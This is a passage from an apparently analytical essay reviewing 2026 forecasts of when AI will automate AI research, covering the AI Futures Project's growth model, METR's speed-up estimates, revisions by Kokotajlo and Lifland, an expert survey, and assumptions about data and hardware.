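Unlike simple extrapolation, a growth model can account for better AI speeding up research, but its results depend on quantities that nobody has measured well. The AI Futures Project therefore runs many simulations with different values for these quantities. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. After METR's assessment, the group kept only the simulations that matched this speed-up. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

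This is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but it relies on the few simulations that fit, and their other assumptions may be wrong. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. They could not firmly conclude why their model had been so far off. Their simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several of the methods use Anthropic's data or the same METR assessment.

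A growth model can also attribute to AI a speedup that has another cause. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli notes that it did not rule out more compute for experiments. Using a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Tadepalli estimates that twice the expected experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no change in AI's help. If so, a twofold acceleration would still leave a factor of about 1.6 to explain, so the extra compute would weaken the case for short timelines but not remove it.

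Experts can account for things that models leave out. Lifland adds time for unknown mistakes in the group's model. Brendan Halstead, another member, lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. But such adjustments are hard to check, and people who read the same reports and talk to each other are likely to make the same errors.

Prediction markets could in principle gather more independent opinions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that they cover few questions and that people exploit the rules for deciding the answer. Markets also normally pay out on what happens, while most of the forecasts above assume that nobody slows AI down. A price of 30% could therefore mean that traders think automating research is difficult, or that they expect governments to stop it. Specialised AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary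 questions, but Alexander says researchers still need to find out how well they handle conditional questions.

### The record so far

OpenAI set itself the goal of building an automated "AI research intern" by September 2026 and announced that month that it had done so. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the company defines the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI both wrote this definition and judged whether its system met it. Its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be a much better test if the system has to choose its own problems.

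Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research tried to make this prediction precise enough to test and judged it unlikely to come true.

Several outside forecasters have been too cautious this year. Greenblatt's forecast of a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 looks too low next to the 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. It could still prove nearly right, because METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 times. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By early March, Cotra considered this much too conservative, and Clark reports that Cotra later thought it was not unreasonable to expect about 100 hours.

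The AI 2027 group has made errors in both directions. When they published the scenario in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. By the start of 2026, his median for an automated coder, a slightly easier milestone, was early 2032. He then moved it earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median |
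|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of a date by June 2027 and a 10% chance of one after October 2070. A single median leaves out most of that uncertainty. The group's revisions in 2026 have all brought the dates forward. This suggests that it reacted too slowly to the year's evidence, because forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it immediately.

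In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the group's scenario predicted, and they later raised this to about 75%. In August, AI's effect on the speed of research was further behind the scenario than most other measures. In November, after METR's assessment, the group estimated that this effect was five months ahead of the scenario. Research cannot have sped up that much in three months, so most of the change must come from better information about Anthropic or from an error in one of the two estimates.

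For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. They asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters.

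Those figures now look low. Epoch AI had already found that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024. If developers as a whole have since become 1.4 times faster, according to one of METR's estimates, progress is now nearly three times as fast as it was before April 2024. At Anthropic's rate, it would be well over three times as fast. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's index is not the survey's measure, and the faster pace has to last two years.

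The survey also asked what would change the participants' minds. When asked to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the specialists' median barely changed, to 20.5%. The groups disagreed much more about the effects on society. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the specialists' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The survey had only 18 participants, so replacing a few of them could have changed the medians considerably.

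### What forecasters assume about hardware and data

Clark's forecast could come true without automated chipmaking. It does cover some data work, because Clark counts cleaning and reading data among the tasks that take researchers a few hours and that AI can already do.

Patel has written about data in the most detail. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study of datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic data. Machine learning researchers do this work without being experts in other subjects, so Patel expects AI systems that do research to be able to do it too.

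One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that the hard part is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model cannot game. Patel suggests measures such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters a new video game. These are good tests of general learning, but a developer can't use them to judge whether a legal opinion is sound. Patel's study covers pre-training, whereas companies use much of the expert data they buy for post-training.

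The AI Futures Project's model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland guesses that modelling data properly would make the dates a bit later, at least where developers cannot fully rely on synthetic data. The model also leaves out the automation of hardware research and production, and both Lifland and Halstead shorten the later stages of their forecasts to allow for it. Halstead limits the time between an automated coder and AI that beats top experts. Each simulation uses a limit of two, five or ten years, or no limit, with equal probability. These limits are a cautious allowance for an unknown and do not depend on any estimate of how soon robots could staff a factory.

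In the AI Futures Project's forecast, the process can begin without automated hardware work, which would speed it up. Erdil gives more weight to existing limits on chips and real-world data, because his main question is how far software can improve while those limits stay fixed. Participants in METR's survey thought the growth of physical computing was unlikely to accelerate much, and expected post-training to speed up most.

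Of the forecasters covered here, only Cotra and Lee, in their exchange on self-sufficient AI, gave a date for a milestone that explicitly includes mines, power plants and chip factories. Even Lee's median of 50 years is compatible with a company automating its research in 2027, because that company could keep buying chips that people make.
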